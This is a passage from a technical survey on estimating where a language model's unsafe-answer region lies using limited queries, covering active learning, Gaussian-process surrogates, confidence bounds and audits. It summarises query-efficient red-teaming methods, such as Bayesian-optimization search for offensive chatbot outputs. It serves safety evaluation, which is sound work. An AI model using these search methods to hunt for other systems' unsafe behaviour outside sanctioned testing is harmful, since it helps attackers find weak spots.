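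They also study limiting the share of inputs left undecided instead of penalizing undecided inputs. This suits an evaluator whose colleagues can review, for example, 5% of prompts by hand. The method then has to estimate the two thresholds, which requires information about how common different inputs are.

In the doctoral thesis *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023, revised 2025), Zhu gets a much stronger result by comparing a map that may abstain with the best map that must always give a verdict, whereas Shekhar and colleagues compare theirs with the best map that may abstain. Zhu sets the penalty for abstaining slightly below that for a random guess, for example 0.4 instead of 0.5.

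Suppose abstaining at a point counts as 0.4 of an error. The best abstaining map then switches from "undecided" to "unsafe" at η = 0.6. To match that map everywhere, the evaluator must distinguish η = 0.599 from η = 0.601, which takes hundreds of thousands of answers. Under Zhu's standard, "unsafe" is acceptable at both values, because the best map that never abstains also labels both "unsafe". The evaluator then only needs to measure η to within a fixed fraction of the discount on abstention (0.1 here), however small the target error is.

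For whole maps, Zhu proves that the number of queries grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), where ε is the target error, with no assumption about noise or ties. The result has three main conditions. The evaluator must know a family of functions that contains η. The family must have a finite pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible it is. Its disagreement coefficient, a version of the quantity in Wang's analysis of smooth boundaries, must also be bounded. (A variant tolerates a family that only approximates η, provided that the approximation error is no larger than ε.)

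These conditions exclude the setting of the no-gain theorem, because the family of all smooth functions is too flexible to have a finite pseudo-dimension. Zhu claims to overcome ties only for simpler families. If η is a linear function of the two coordinates, the number of queries is of order 3 × 3/0.1², or 900, before constants and logarithms. A polynomial of degree ten, which could describe a handful of separate pockets, has 66 coefficients, and the same formula gives about 436,000 queries.

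Evaluators with a small budget can still use part of this idea. Zhu's method abstains only where η is close to 1/2, and it stops querying there. Methods that query every uncertain point can use up their budgets on points where either verdict would be about equally accurate. A similar stopping rule is easy to add to the rough plan, and the evaluator can report the undecided cells as places where a large share of answers are unsafe.

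### Rare pockets

An unsafe region can also be too small to find. If a pocket fills 0.1% of the space, hitting it with 95% probability takes about 3,000 uniformly random queries. If only half the answers inside it are unsafe, seeing an unsafe answer with the same probability takes about 6,000. With the whole budget of 15,000, an evaluator has at least a 95% chance of hitting any given pocket that fills 0.02% or more of the space.

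An even grid does better for compact pockets. A square pocket that fills 0.1% of the example map has sides of 0.032, so a grid of 32 by 32 points, or 1,024 queries, is certain to hit it. A long, thin pocket of the same area could lie between the grid points.

As with pockets on a single line, active querying cannot shorten this search while every answer is safe. Hanneke and Yang (2014) generalize this in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. They allow any distribution of inputs and study families of maps with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. When noise is low, the number of queries an active learner needs depends mainly on what they call the star number. This is the size of the largest set of points in which, for each point, some map in the family differs from a shared reference map at that point and agrees with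 it at all the others.

The star number is 2 for a single crossing on a line. It is unlimited if an unsafe pocket could be anywhere, because however many points we pick, any one of them could be the only unsafe one. Hanneke and Yang cite Dasgupta's 2005 finding that, without noise, active learning has essentially no worst-case advantage for intervals, which are pockets on a line.

Hanneke and Yang prove that, with noisy answers, active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning for every family with a finite VC dimension, except at extreme noise levels. Their method accounts for how noisy the answers are at each point, so it doesn't waste too many queries on the noisiest points. Their result is consistent with the no-gain theorem, which concerns the much larger family of all smooth functions. Kpotufe and colleagues leave open whether ties have a similar effect in simpler families.

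When answers are noisy, an active evaluator still has to search the whole map, but it can save queries on confirming what the search finds. Suppose η is 0.9 in the square pocket and 0.1 everywhere else. A passive evaluator can query each of the 1,024 grid points 11 times and report any point with at least seven unsafe answers, which takes about 11,300 queries. An active evaluator can query each point twice, drop those with two safe answers, and query each of the roughly 195 remaining points nine more times, for a total of about 3,800 queries. Both evaluators find the pocket about 99% of the time and rarely report a false one.

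Smoothness assumptions can rule out dangerous pockets without the evaluator noticing. A round pocket that fills 0.1% of the example map has a radius of 0.018. If η is 1/2 at its edge and λ = 1, η can be at most 0.518 at its centre. To reach 0.9 there, η would need a slope of at least 22. An evaluator who labels cells using λ = 1 has assumed that no such pocket exists, so the resulting guarantee is not evidence against one.

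The smoothness condition in *Nonparametric adaptive active learning under local smoothness condition* carries a related risk because it requires η to change slowly among rare prompts, which a malicious user may deliberately look for. The condition limits how much η can change between two points by the share of inputs near them, so η can change rapidly only among common prompts.

### What a graded score can add

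A judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 can provide a signal before any answer counts as unsafe. Answers near a pocket may become more detailed or more compliant, and their scores may rise. If scores are noticeably higher within three times the radius of the 0.1% pocket, the area that gives a signal is nine times as large as the pocket. About 330 random queries, instead of 3,000, are then enough to hit that area with 95% probability, and the evaluator can follow rising scores from there. The advantage can be much larger in more dimensions. In ten dimensions, a zone only 1.5 times as wide as the pocket has 58 times its volume.

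Scores shorten the search only if they rise near the pocket. If the model refuses in the same words everywhere outside it, the scores are flat and the search takes as long as it would without them. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger, as when a judge gives higher marks to any answer that discusses the topic. An evaluator can test a score on a known unsafe region by checking whether the score rises before the verdict changes. Similarity to prompts that have already failed is another possible signal, and it helped Broadwater and Broadwater find hidden failures.

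Scores are more useful for choosing queries, including through surrogate models such as Gaussian processes, than for drawing the final boundary, because two points can have the same average score but different probabilities η of an unsafe answer. Suppose that an answer counts as unsafe when it scores above 0.5. At one point, every answer scores 0.4. At another, half the answers score 0 and half score 0.8. The average score is 0.4 at both points, but η is 0 at the first and 0.5 at the second.

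## Surrogate models that choose the next query

To find where an expensive simulation or measurement crosses a limit, engineers usually fit a surrogate to the results they already have. In AI testing, a surrogate is a statistical model that is quick to run and predicts the unsafe probability η at every point on the map, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The evaluator queries the point where it is least certain whether η is above or below the threshold τ, refits the surrogate with the new answer, and repeats. Each answer also improves the predictions at nearby points, whereas the three-point search discards its counts each time it halves an interval. But the evaluator has to make an assumption about how far each answer's influence extends.

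### From a few answers to a prediction everywhere

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats η as a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two points. A popular choice is

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is how far η typically strays from its average and ℓ is the length scale. Points much closer together than ℓ have almost the same η, and points several length scales apart are nearly unrelated.

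Suppose that the evaluator starts with a mean of 0.5 everywhere, s = 0.3 and ℓ = 0.2, and sends 25 prompts from the centre of the example map. Two of the answers are unsafe, a share of 0.08, and the variance of that share is at most 0.25/25 = 0.01. With one measurement y at x₀ and noise variance w, the updated mean and variance at any point x are

μ(x) = 0.5 + k(x, x₀)·(y − 0.5)/(s² + w),

σ²(x) = s² − k(x, x₀)²/(s² + w).

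This gives a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.095 at the centre. At a distance of 0.2 from the centre, the mean is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.245. In the corners of the map, 0.71 from the centre, the mean and standard deviation are almost unchanged at 0.5 and 0.3.

With many measurements, vectors and a matrix replace the single numbers, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. An evaluator can reduce this time by averaging the answers in each cell. Replacing 15,000 answers with 625 cell averages cuts the computation by a factor of about 14,000.

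### The straddle score

Bryan and colleagues proposed a simple rule for choosing the next query in 2005. The evaluator computes the straddle score

1.96σ − |μ − τ|

at every candidate point and queries the point with the highest score. The score is the distance by which the 95% interval, μ ± 1.96σ, extends past the threshold. It is negative when the whole interval lies on one side. The table compares three points for τ = 0.5.

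| Point | μ | σ | 95% interval | Straddle score | Chance that η is on the other side of τ from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.078 | 34% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.69 | 0.192 | 16% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 to 1.10 | −0.204 | 0.003% |

The evaluator queries B. Its mean is further from the threshold than A's, but so little is known about it that η could well be 0.65. (The intervals for B and C include impossible probabilities, because a Gaussian process has no built-in limits at 0 and 1.)

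A rule based on the last column would pick A instead. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) starts from this idea and looks for the point where the surrogate's verdict is least confident. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this search can get stuck. If η at A really is 0.499, the verdict there stays uncertain after thousands of answers, and the rule keeps selecting A instead of B. The straddle score is less prone to this because each answer at A reduces σ there and so lowers A's score.

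### Deciding when a point is settled

The straddle score chooses queries but has no stopping rule. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) turns the same idea into a method that has one, along with a guarantee. The method gives each point an interval of μ ± √β·σ and keeps only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals for that point. A point joins the upper set if its whole interval lies above τ − ε and the lower set if its whole interval lies below τ + ε, and these labels are permanent. The method then queries the most ambiguous unlabelled point, and it stops when every point has a label.

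With probability at least 1 − δ, every label is then right for some threshold within ε of τ. The proof assumes that the unknown function really is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. For the kernel above, the number of queries T needed is the smallest that satisfies

T/(ln T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²,

where C depends on the kernel's settings and δ. With two coordinates and T = 15,000, the left side is only 1.75. Even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing better than ε = 0.76, which is useless for a probability. The theorem's intervals are also very wide. For 625 cells and δ = 0.05, √β rises from 4.5 at the first query to 7.6 at the last. Gotovos and colleagues call the bound fairly conservative and used a constant of 3 in their own experiments.

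Those experiments mapped where internet delays exceed 200 milliseconds and where chlorophyll in Lake Zurich exceeds a fixed concentration. The paper's method and the straddle score performed about equally well, and both clearly beat always querying the point with the largest σ. The paper also gives a way to choose queries in batches, which matters to an evaluator who shares an access point with other testers. Taking the 30 highest-scoring points at once produces clusters of near-duplicates. The evaluator can avoid this by updating σ after each choice and leaving μ unchanged until the answers arrive, because σ depends only on where the queries are, not on the answers. Batches of 30 chosen this way did only slightly worse than single queries.

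In many problems, some points lie so close to the threshold τ that no realistic number of queries will classify them. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore allow a third label, "undecided", for points within ε/2 of τ. For each point, they calculate the probabilities that η is above τ, below τ, and outside the undecided band. The smallest of these, r(x), measures the remaining doubt, and they next query the point where r is largest.

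With ε = 0.1, r is 0.34 at A and 0.16 at B, so the first query goes to A. Suppose further answers halve A's standard deviation to 0.025 and leave its mean at 0.48. The chance that η is above 0.5 is still 21%, so a rule based on that chance alone would keep querying A. But the chance that η lies outside the band from 0.45 to 0.55 has fallen to 12%, so the search moves to B.

The search stops when the values of r over all candidate points add up to less than 1%. The probability that every label is correct is then at least 99%. Ishibashi and colleagues prove this by adding up the error probabilities of the individual points, so the result requires a finite list of candidates. More importantly, the 99% figure assumes that the true function is a draw from the fitted surrogate, with the kernel settings estimated from the data.

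The paper tests its stopping rule on three artificial functions and on measurements of two silicon ingots. A simpler rule, which stops only when every point is clearly above or below the threshold, often failed to stop before the budget ran out. The paper's rule stopped after accuracy had levelled off, though usually later than necessary. On the artificial functions, no method of choosing queries, including the straddle score and the paper's own, clearly beat querying the point with the largest σ. This conflicts with the 2013 results and suggests that the choice of score sometimes matters little.

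Yes-or-no answers make the stopping rule much harder to satisfy. r must average below 0.000016 for its sum over 625 cells to be less than 0.01. With ε = 0.1, a cell where η is exactly 0.5 then needs a σ of about 0.012. That takes as much information as roughly 1,900 answers provide, though some of it can come from neighbouring cells. Ishibashi and colleagues set ε indirectly, by choosing how many measurements to allow for each undecidable point, and they chose five. For single answers about safety and s = 0.3, their formula then gives an ε of about 1.5, which would make every point count as undecided.

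An evaluator can also drop the undecided label. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) labels each point by whether the surrogate's mean prediction there is above the threshold. Every point then gets a label, but the map doesn't show which labels are reliable and which are little better than guesses.

### Surrogates for yes-or-no answers

The formulas so far assume normally distributed measurement errors with a known, constant variance. The variance of a single answer is η(1 − η), which is 0.25 at η = 0.5 but 0.0099 at η = 0.01. Pooling a few dozen answers per point makes the assumption reasonable near a threshold of 1/2. Near a threshold of 1%, a surrogate that uses 0.25 everywhere overstates the noise variance by a factor of about 25.

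*Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, gives a guarantee for when the experimenter can choose between noise levels with different costs. An evaluator could treat one answer and a batch of 25 as two such levels. A cheap judge and a human reviewer would fit less easily, because the cheap judge's errors are mostly consistent, so averaging does not remove them.

Gaussian process classification handles yes-or-no answers directly. It models a hidden quantity that can take any value and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If that curve is the cumulative normal distribution, a probability threshold of 1% corresponds to a hidden value of −2.33, and one of 50% to 0. However, the updated surrogate has no exact formula. This is a serious problem for look-ahead rules, which calculate how the surrogate would change after a safe or an unsafe answer to each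 candidate query.

*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) derives analytic expressions for the probability that each point lies below the threshold after either response to a query. These expressions make look-ahead rules practical for yes-or-no labels, which are typical of the human perception experiments that motivated the work. They take the fitted surrogate as given, including its kernel, so they do not correct for a wrong kernel.

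### When the length scale is too long

The kernel encodes the smoothness assumptions that α and λ describe in the theory. With the kernel above, the slope of η in any direction has a standard deviation of s/ℓ, so a longer length scale corresponds to a smaller λ. The kernel's form corresponds to α. The kernel above produces extremely smooth functions, while the Matérn family, another common choice, has a separate parameter for roughness.

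A length scale that is too long makes the surrogate's intervals too narrow far from any data. With the same 25 answers from the centre of the map, two of them unsafe, changing ℓ from 0.2 to 2 gives a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.136 in the corners, so the 95% interval ends at 0.41. The surrogate now classifies the entire map as safe from one small batch in the middle. The straddle score is negative everywhere, and Ishibashi and colleagues' r is small enough that only their strict limit on its sum would prevent an early stop. With ℓ = 0.2, the interval in the corners covers every possible probability, which correctly reflects the lack of data there.

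Evaluators rarely know ℓ and usually fit it to the same queries they use for the map. The standard method chooses the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Ishibashi and colleagues refit the kernel this way after every query and add mild prior assumptions to prevent large swings. But answers from a flat part of the map favour a long length scale. Suppose the evaluator begins with a grid of 5 by 5 points, 0.2 apart, and finds all of them safe. A round pocket covering about 6% of the map could lie between four neighbouring points without touching any of them. The fitted length scale will be long, so the surrogate will predict low η in the pocket with little uncertainty. The straddle score will then direct no queries there, and the evaluator will not collect the evidence that would correct the fit.

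A single length scale also fits some maps badly, even with plenty of data. If η is nearly constant across the safe region but rises from 0.2 to 0.8 within a narrow strip, the safe region needs a long length scale and the strip needs a short one, so a value in between will blur the boundary.

Gotovos and colleagues fitted the kernel to data separate from the queries under test. They set aside 200 measurements of the internet delays and used a second set of measurements for the lake. An evaluator could similarly fit the kernel to a dense map of an earlier or cheaper model. The boundary could be in a different place in the new model, but the smoothness would have to carry over. It might not, since retraining made the boundary much sharper in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment on political requests.

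Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) deal with the problem by adding a variance term to their rule for choosing queries, so that some queries still go to areas where the surrogate is uncertain. They show that the method continues to explore even if the surrogate's starting assumptions are wrong. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not establish how much the method will explore in 15,000 queries.

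Locatelli and colleagues' adaptive methods limit the damage from a wrong guess about smoothness by starting with the roughest guess and never overwriting a label. Fitting a length scale lacks this protection, but it doesn't split the budget into 81 tiny runs as their methods do.

Making labels permanent helps only when the earliest labels depend on the weakest assumptions. Gotovos and colleagues' method also makes every label permanent, but its first labels depend on the same kernel as its later ones. In Ishibashi and colleagues' tests, another method with permanent labels tended to end with lower accuracy than the others because it couldn't correct early mistakes.

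An evaluator can use part of the adaptive idea without extra queries by fitting several surrogates with different length scales to the same answers and labeling a point only if they all agree. In the example, ℓ = 2 would label the corners safe and ℓ = 0.2 would not, so the corners stay undecided and the next queries go there. As with α and λ, it is safer to overestimate roughness, which here means using a length scale that is too short. It also makes sense to use part of the budget on an even grid before fitting any surrogate, and to send a small share of later queries to random points.

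### Surrogates in engineering tests

In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) studied simulators whose output jumps abruptly. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel turns the jump into a slope and can put the boundary in the wrong place. They instead used a support vector machine, a classifier that learns only which side of the boundary each point is on. They report that it reconstructed the boundaries of such simulators better than Gaussian processes did.

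Betti and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries for this classifier on three wavy boundaries in two dimensions, with 100 to 150 queries and 200 repetitions. Always querying the points closest to the estimated boundary worked badly on the two wavier ones, because the queries piled up in a few places and missed whole stretches of the boundary. Measured by the largest distance between the true and estimated boundaries, this method did worse than spreading points evenly without using any answers. Choosing points near the estimated boundary but far from each other worked much better. On the waviest boundary, even that method did worse than evenly spread points at first, and they suggest a larger initial sample for boundaries known to be complicated.

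Their simulators gave exact answers, so the results don't show how well the methods work with noise. A jump is also less likely on a map of prompts, where the scorer's errors in the coordinates turn it into a slope. But if those errors are 0.05, the slope is still steep enough that a surrogate with a length scale of 0.2 or more would smooth it noticeably.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) uses the straddle score for a different purpose, to help find an upper bound on how often a controlled machine fails when it starts from a supposedly safe condition. The method fits a Gaussian process directly to labels of 0 and 1, choosing most queries with the straddle score and the rest at random. It then draws a simple shape around the region where the surrogate predicts failure and takes a fresh sample, with a fraction *a*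 of the points from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution of starting conditions.

This sample contains more failures than ordinary conditions would produce, so each failure has a weight equal to its ordinary probability density divided by its density in the sample. Suppose a = 0.15 and the predicted region holds 1% of ordinary conditions, spread evenly. A failure inside the region then counts as 0.063 of a failure, and one outside it counts as 1.18. If the surrogate has missed part of the failure region, some failures will have the larger weight, which makes the bound less precise. The bound remains valid because it doesn't depend on the surrogate being right.

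Dietrich and colleagues tested their surrogate-based bound on the failure rate of a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, using a million samples and a confidence level of 99.9999%. The true failure rate was about 0.0137. Their bound was 0.0138 and the standard bound from ordinary sampling was 0.0143, so the surrogate removed most of the excess over the true rate, even though the learned region missed some failures. On a braking system for cars, the gap between their bound and the true rate shrank roughly as 1/N for N samples, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

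Evaluators of language models can likewise use a surrogate only to choose queries, then draw conclusions from a count of fresh answers. However, the study's goal was to estimate a failure rate, and it doesn't measure how accurately the surrogate located the edge of the failure region.

### Surrogates on language models

Three methods tested on language models save many queries, but none is designed to locate a boundary. The oldest, from *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), is designed to collect as many varied failures as possible and was tested on several long-outdated chatbots. It represents each prompt by its sentence embedding, fits a Gaussian process to a classifier's scores for the offensiveness of the answers, and chooses prompts that have a high expected score and differ from the failures already found.

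In a test with 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, 10.3% of the prompts that the surrogate model chose from a pool of a million machine-written ones drew offensive answers, compared with 0.8% of randomly chosen prompts. A version that could also edit the prompts reached 39.1%. The best competing method reached 12.0%, even though it had access to the chatbot's answers to the whole pool.

Some of the gains came more from a good input feature than from the surrogate. On another pool, the surrogate alone raised the share of offensive answers from 4.2% to 11.4%. Picking the most offensive prompts reached 41.5%, and adding prompt offensiveness to the surrogate as a feature raised the share to 52.5%. The method also fits a separate length scale for every feature to the same queries, so it is exposed to the length-scale problem. This matters less when the goal is to collect failures, since a wrong length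 scale can make the search miss some failures but can't produce false ones. But a successful search will place many queries deep inside the unsafe region, where they provide little information about the boundary.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is mainly designed to estimate a model's average score accurately, but it also uses the same surrogate to look for failures. It learns the kernel from other models' results instead of fitting it to the new model's answers. If models that fail one question also tend to fail another, the kernel gives the two questions a high covariance, whatever their wording. The evaluator then chooses the questions whose answers will most reduce the uncertainty of the average.

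The table shows the average error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash after querying 1% of each benchmark. ToxicChat, Jigsaw and DICES are safety benchmarks, but they test whether the model's judgements about safety match people's, not whether it gives unsafe answers.

| Benchmark | Random questions | ProEval, other models' scores on the same questions | ProEval, no earlier results for the benchmark or the model |
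|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Jigsaw | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| DICES | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.260 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

On four benchmarks, competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many queries as ProEval to come within one percentage point of the true rate, and ProEval sometimes needed only one or two. An estimate based on two answers comes almost entirely from the other models, so it is reliable only if the new model resembles them. Huang and colleagues found that learning from badly matched models could increase the error up to a hundredfold. They therefore group models with similar results and give no estimate when the group has fewer than three members. Their theoretical limit on the error is useful only when there are more earlier models than test questions, and the experiments used 16 models in all. This kind of surrogate helps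 least when a new model behaves unlike its predecessors, which is the most important case for a safety evaluator.

To find failures, ProEval queries the most uncertain question among those where μ + βσ reaches the failure threshold. This is closer to boundary mapping than the earlier red-teaming method because it prefers uncertain points to the worst ones. Huang and colleagues tested the search only on reasoning tasks, with 100 queries per run. When the search chose from existing questions on implicit reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48.0% of them, compared with 17.3% of random ones. In mathematics, the rates were 30.0% and 7.0%. When a language model wrote new questions, the surrogate's guidance helped a great deal in mathematics, but on implicit reasoning one guided version did slightly worse than unguided writing (26.0% against 30.3%).

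Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, want to rank models by safety. They don't use a Gaussian process. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, predicts the chance p of a safe answer as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a·(ability − difficulty))).

This is the formula Wang and colleagues used for pass rates, with an extra number a for how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The evaluator estimates each prompt's a and difficulty from earlier models' results. For a new model, the evaluator next picks the prompt with the largest a²·p·(1 − p) at the current estimate of the model's ability. For a given a, this is largest at p = 1/2, where the outcome is least predictable.

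Active selection's advantage over random selection depends on the benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 82 models on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts. For ten models left out of the fitting, six actively selected prompts per model reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. Random selection caught up at about 50 prompts. On HarmBench, random selection was as good from the start, with a correlation of 0.92 at 17 prompts compared with 0.90 for active selection. On SafetyBench, random selection was better at large budgets, reaching 0.97 with 3,000 prompts compared with 0.82 for active selection.

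Item response theory defines a boundary in only one dimension. It predicts that a model will be unsafe on every prompt whose difficulty exceeds the model's ability and safe on all the others. This is the single-crossing assumption again, and it fails if a model handles one subject well and another badly. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. They measure success by the ranking, which can be right even if the formula mispredicts many individual prompts.

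None of the three studies compares an estimated boundary with a true one. That comparison requires a reference map accurate enough to treat as the truth. If a model can practically be queried 250,000 times, an evaluator could build this map by collecting 400 answers in each of the 625 cells of the example map, which would measure η with a standard error of at most 0.025. The evaluator could then run the straddle score, cell refinement and an even grid with 15,000 queries each and measure how far their boundaries lie from the reference.

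## How far a finished map can be trusted

A finished map should come with error bars, such as "the boundary lies within 0.03 of this line, with 95% confidence". Adaptive methods do not supply them, and in general no better method can. Locatelli and colleagues' method reaches the best rate without knowing the smoothness α, but the evaluator never learns α, so doesn't know how accurate the map is. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive nonparametric confidence sets*, write that an adaptive estimator "does not reveal which model it adapts to".

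### Two boundaries that 15,000 queries cannot tell apart

A confidence set is a collection of boundaries, computed from the answers, that should include the true one. It is honest at the 95% level if it includes the true boundary at least 95% of the time for every boundary the evaluator considers possible, rough or smooth. Ideally, an honest set would also be small when the true boundary is smooth.

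Suppose boundary A is level at v = 0.5, and boundary B is the same except for one V-shaped dip, 0.04 wide and 0.02 deep. If η rises by 1 per unit of authority near the boundary, the dip changes η by at most 0.02. The dip could be in any of 25 vertical strips, and with 15,000 queries at least one strip gets no more than 600 on average. Even if all 600 went to the middle of that strip, the share of unsafe answers would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, as large as the dip's greatest effect. Checking one strip with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 6,800 answers, or 170,000 for all 25, and choosing queries actively doesn't help, as with rare pockets.

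An evaluator can estimate the boundary accurately without being able to tell A from B. A level line will be nearly right if the boundary is A, and wrong by about 0.02 in one place if it is B. Both errors are small for boundaries of their kind. But A and B produce almost the same answers, so error bars that closed tightly around the level line whenever the answers looked like A's would usually miss B. Reliable error bars must therefore usually reach down to 0.48, even when the boundary is A.

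Cai and Low (2004), in *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals*, give a formula for this. Suppose a quantity has one of two values, a distance D apart, and the evaluator has one normally distributed measurement with standard deviation σ. An interval that covers the true value with probability 1 − δ must then contain both values with a probability of at least

1 − δ − Φ(D/σ − z),

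where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With D and σ both 0.02, the result is 69%.

As the budget grows, an honest margin shrinks more slowly than one that assumes the boundary is level. With 15,000 queries, an evaluator who knew the boundary was level could pool all the answers and locate it to within 0.008. The undetectable dip is 2.5 times as deep as that. With 1.5 million queries, the margin would be 0.0008 and the undetectable dip about 0.004, five times as deep. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, quote a theorem by Low that this kind of ratio grows without limit. The theorem concerns curves estimated from passive data, but the dip example also allows for active queries.

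Hoffmann and Nickl also show that honest bands that shrink at the right rate exist only if the evaluator rules out rough curves that lie too close to smooth ones. The excluded distance must be at least on the order of the best achievable error for rough curves, about 0.04 on the example map. The evaluator would have to assume that a boundary can have deep dips or none, but not shallow ones, and it is hard to see why that would be true of a language model's boundary.

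Hoffmann and Nickl give a weaker guarantee without this assumption. Their band covers any given curve with the stated probability once there is enough data. However, the amount needed depends on the unknown curve, so an evaluator cannot know whether 15,000 queries are enough.

### Error bars for the average

A narrow dip hardly changes the average error over a whole curve, so honest error bars for the average can partly adapt to the curve's smoothness. Robins and van der Vaart use half the data to estimate the curve and the other half to measure the estimate's average squared error. If the evaluator allows for smoothness as low as 1, their confidence set for a curve on a line shrinks at the best rate for any smoothness between 1 and 2. With 15,000 measurements and ignoring constants, its size is 0.041 for smoothness 1 and 0.021 for smoothness 2. It stays at 0.021 for smoother curves, although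 an evaluator who knew the smoothness was 4 could reach 0.014.

Cai and Low (2006), in *Adaptive confidence balls*, find the same general limit of twice the lowest smoothness. Bull and Nickl (2011), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets in L^2*, show that exceeding it again requires excluding some curves. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness*, extend these results to yes-or-no answers at randomly drawn points. The evaluator needs to know that no part of the map is nearly empty or extremely crowded, but not how the points are distributed. This is the closest result to testing with a pool of prompts, whose distribution is usually unknown. But the guarantee holds only for large samples and concerns the average error in η, so it cannot show that every prompt below a line is safe.

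### Assuming that coarse roughness reveals fine roughness

Error bars for the whole boundary become possible if the boundary is self-similar, so that its roughness at coarse scales indicates its roughness at fine ones. Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, splits a curve into small waves of different widths and counts it as self-similar if, in every range of widths from 2^(−j) down to 2^(−ρj), at least one wave reaches a fixed fraction ε of the largest size the smoothness condition allows. Boundary B fails this test because it is level at every coarse scale and rough only at a fine one.

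Bull proves that the condition is close to the weakest possible, since adaptive bands stop existing if it is relaxed even slightly. If the sizes of the waves are random, the curve is self-similar for some ε and ρ with probability 1. But the evaluator has to choose ε and ρ and cannot confirm the choice from the answers. A trained model's boundary is also not a random curve, and a developer who corrects the model's behaviour on a few specific requests could create the kind of local dent that self-similarity excludes.

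An evaluator who doesn't want to assume self-similarity can fix the roughest boundary they consider possible and accept wide error bars. The earlier ten-line plan does this. Its error of about 0.1 holds with 95% confidence for any boundary with α = 1 and λ = 1, given the plan's assumptions about η, but the error bars don't shrink if the boundary is smoother.

### When adaptation itself fails

In active learning only the error bars fail to adapt, but in a related problem, the contextual bandit, the method itself cannot adapt. In each round the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, without seeing what the other actions would have earned. Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021) give the example of a streaming service that chooses which of two images to show a viewer (*Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*). The learner tries to minimise regret, the total reward it loses over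 T rounds compared with always choosing the better action.

Gur and colleagues prove that no single policy can achieve the best rate at every level of smoothness. In one of their cases, when the smoothness is known to be 1, a policy can keep regret to the order of T^(1/3). But any policy that is optimal for smoothness 2 has regret of at least order T^(2/5) on some problem with smoothness 1. The proof uses a bump much like the dip in boundary B. A policy that does well on smooth problems soon stops trying the action that looks worse, so it misses a small region where that action is better.

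An active evaluator can spend queries looking for such regions because only the final map counts. Testing the roughest guess uses up part of the budget but does no other harm, whereas a bandit learner loses reward with every exploratory choice. *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (2019) finds the same contrast within a single problem, the search for the best point in a continuous range. Not knowing the smoothness increases regret by a logarithmic factor when only the final recommendation counts, but by a power of T, the number of rounds, when every round counts. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the missing rewards of the actions not chosen. Assuming self-similarity again solves the problem, and Gur and colleagues give a policy that adapts under this condition.

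Testing on a live product can become a bandit problem. If a filter blocks every prompt in a region, nobody sees how the model would have answered there, and letting a prompt through as a test may harm a real user.

### A fresh random audit

An evaluator can check a finished map without assuming smoothness. The evaluator stops changing the map, draws new prompts at random from a stated source, sends each one once, and counts how often the judge's verdict differs from the map's prediction. As with the earlier run of 299 safe answers, finding no disagreements in 300 independent checks puts the disagreement rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

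This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the audit limits the average error on prompts from one source, not the largest error. The dip in boundary B covers 0.04% of the map, so there is an 11% chance that at least one of 300 evenly spread prompts lands in it.

Some of the disagreement between the map and the verdicts comes from randomness in the answers. If η rises from 0 at v = 0.4 to 1 at v = 0.8, as in earlier examples, even a perfect map disagrees with 10% of the verdicts on evenly spread prompts. An audit of 300 such prompts would find about 30 disagreements. That would put the disagreement rate below about 13%, but it wouldn't show how much of the disagreement comes from errors in the map.

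A safety evaluator may prefer to audit only the region marked safe and count the unsafe answers there. Even with a perfectly located boundary at v = 0.6, about 8% of answers to evenly spread prompts in that region would be unsafe, because η approaches 1/2 near the boundary. Zero failures in 300 answers is realistic only if the evaluator marks as safe only the prompts below about v = 0.4.

The next table shows what is lost if an audit uses some of the 15,000 queries. The last column uses the rate for α = 1 and κ = 2.

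| Audit queries | 95% upper limit if no verdict disagrees | Increase in the map's boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
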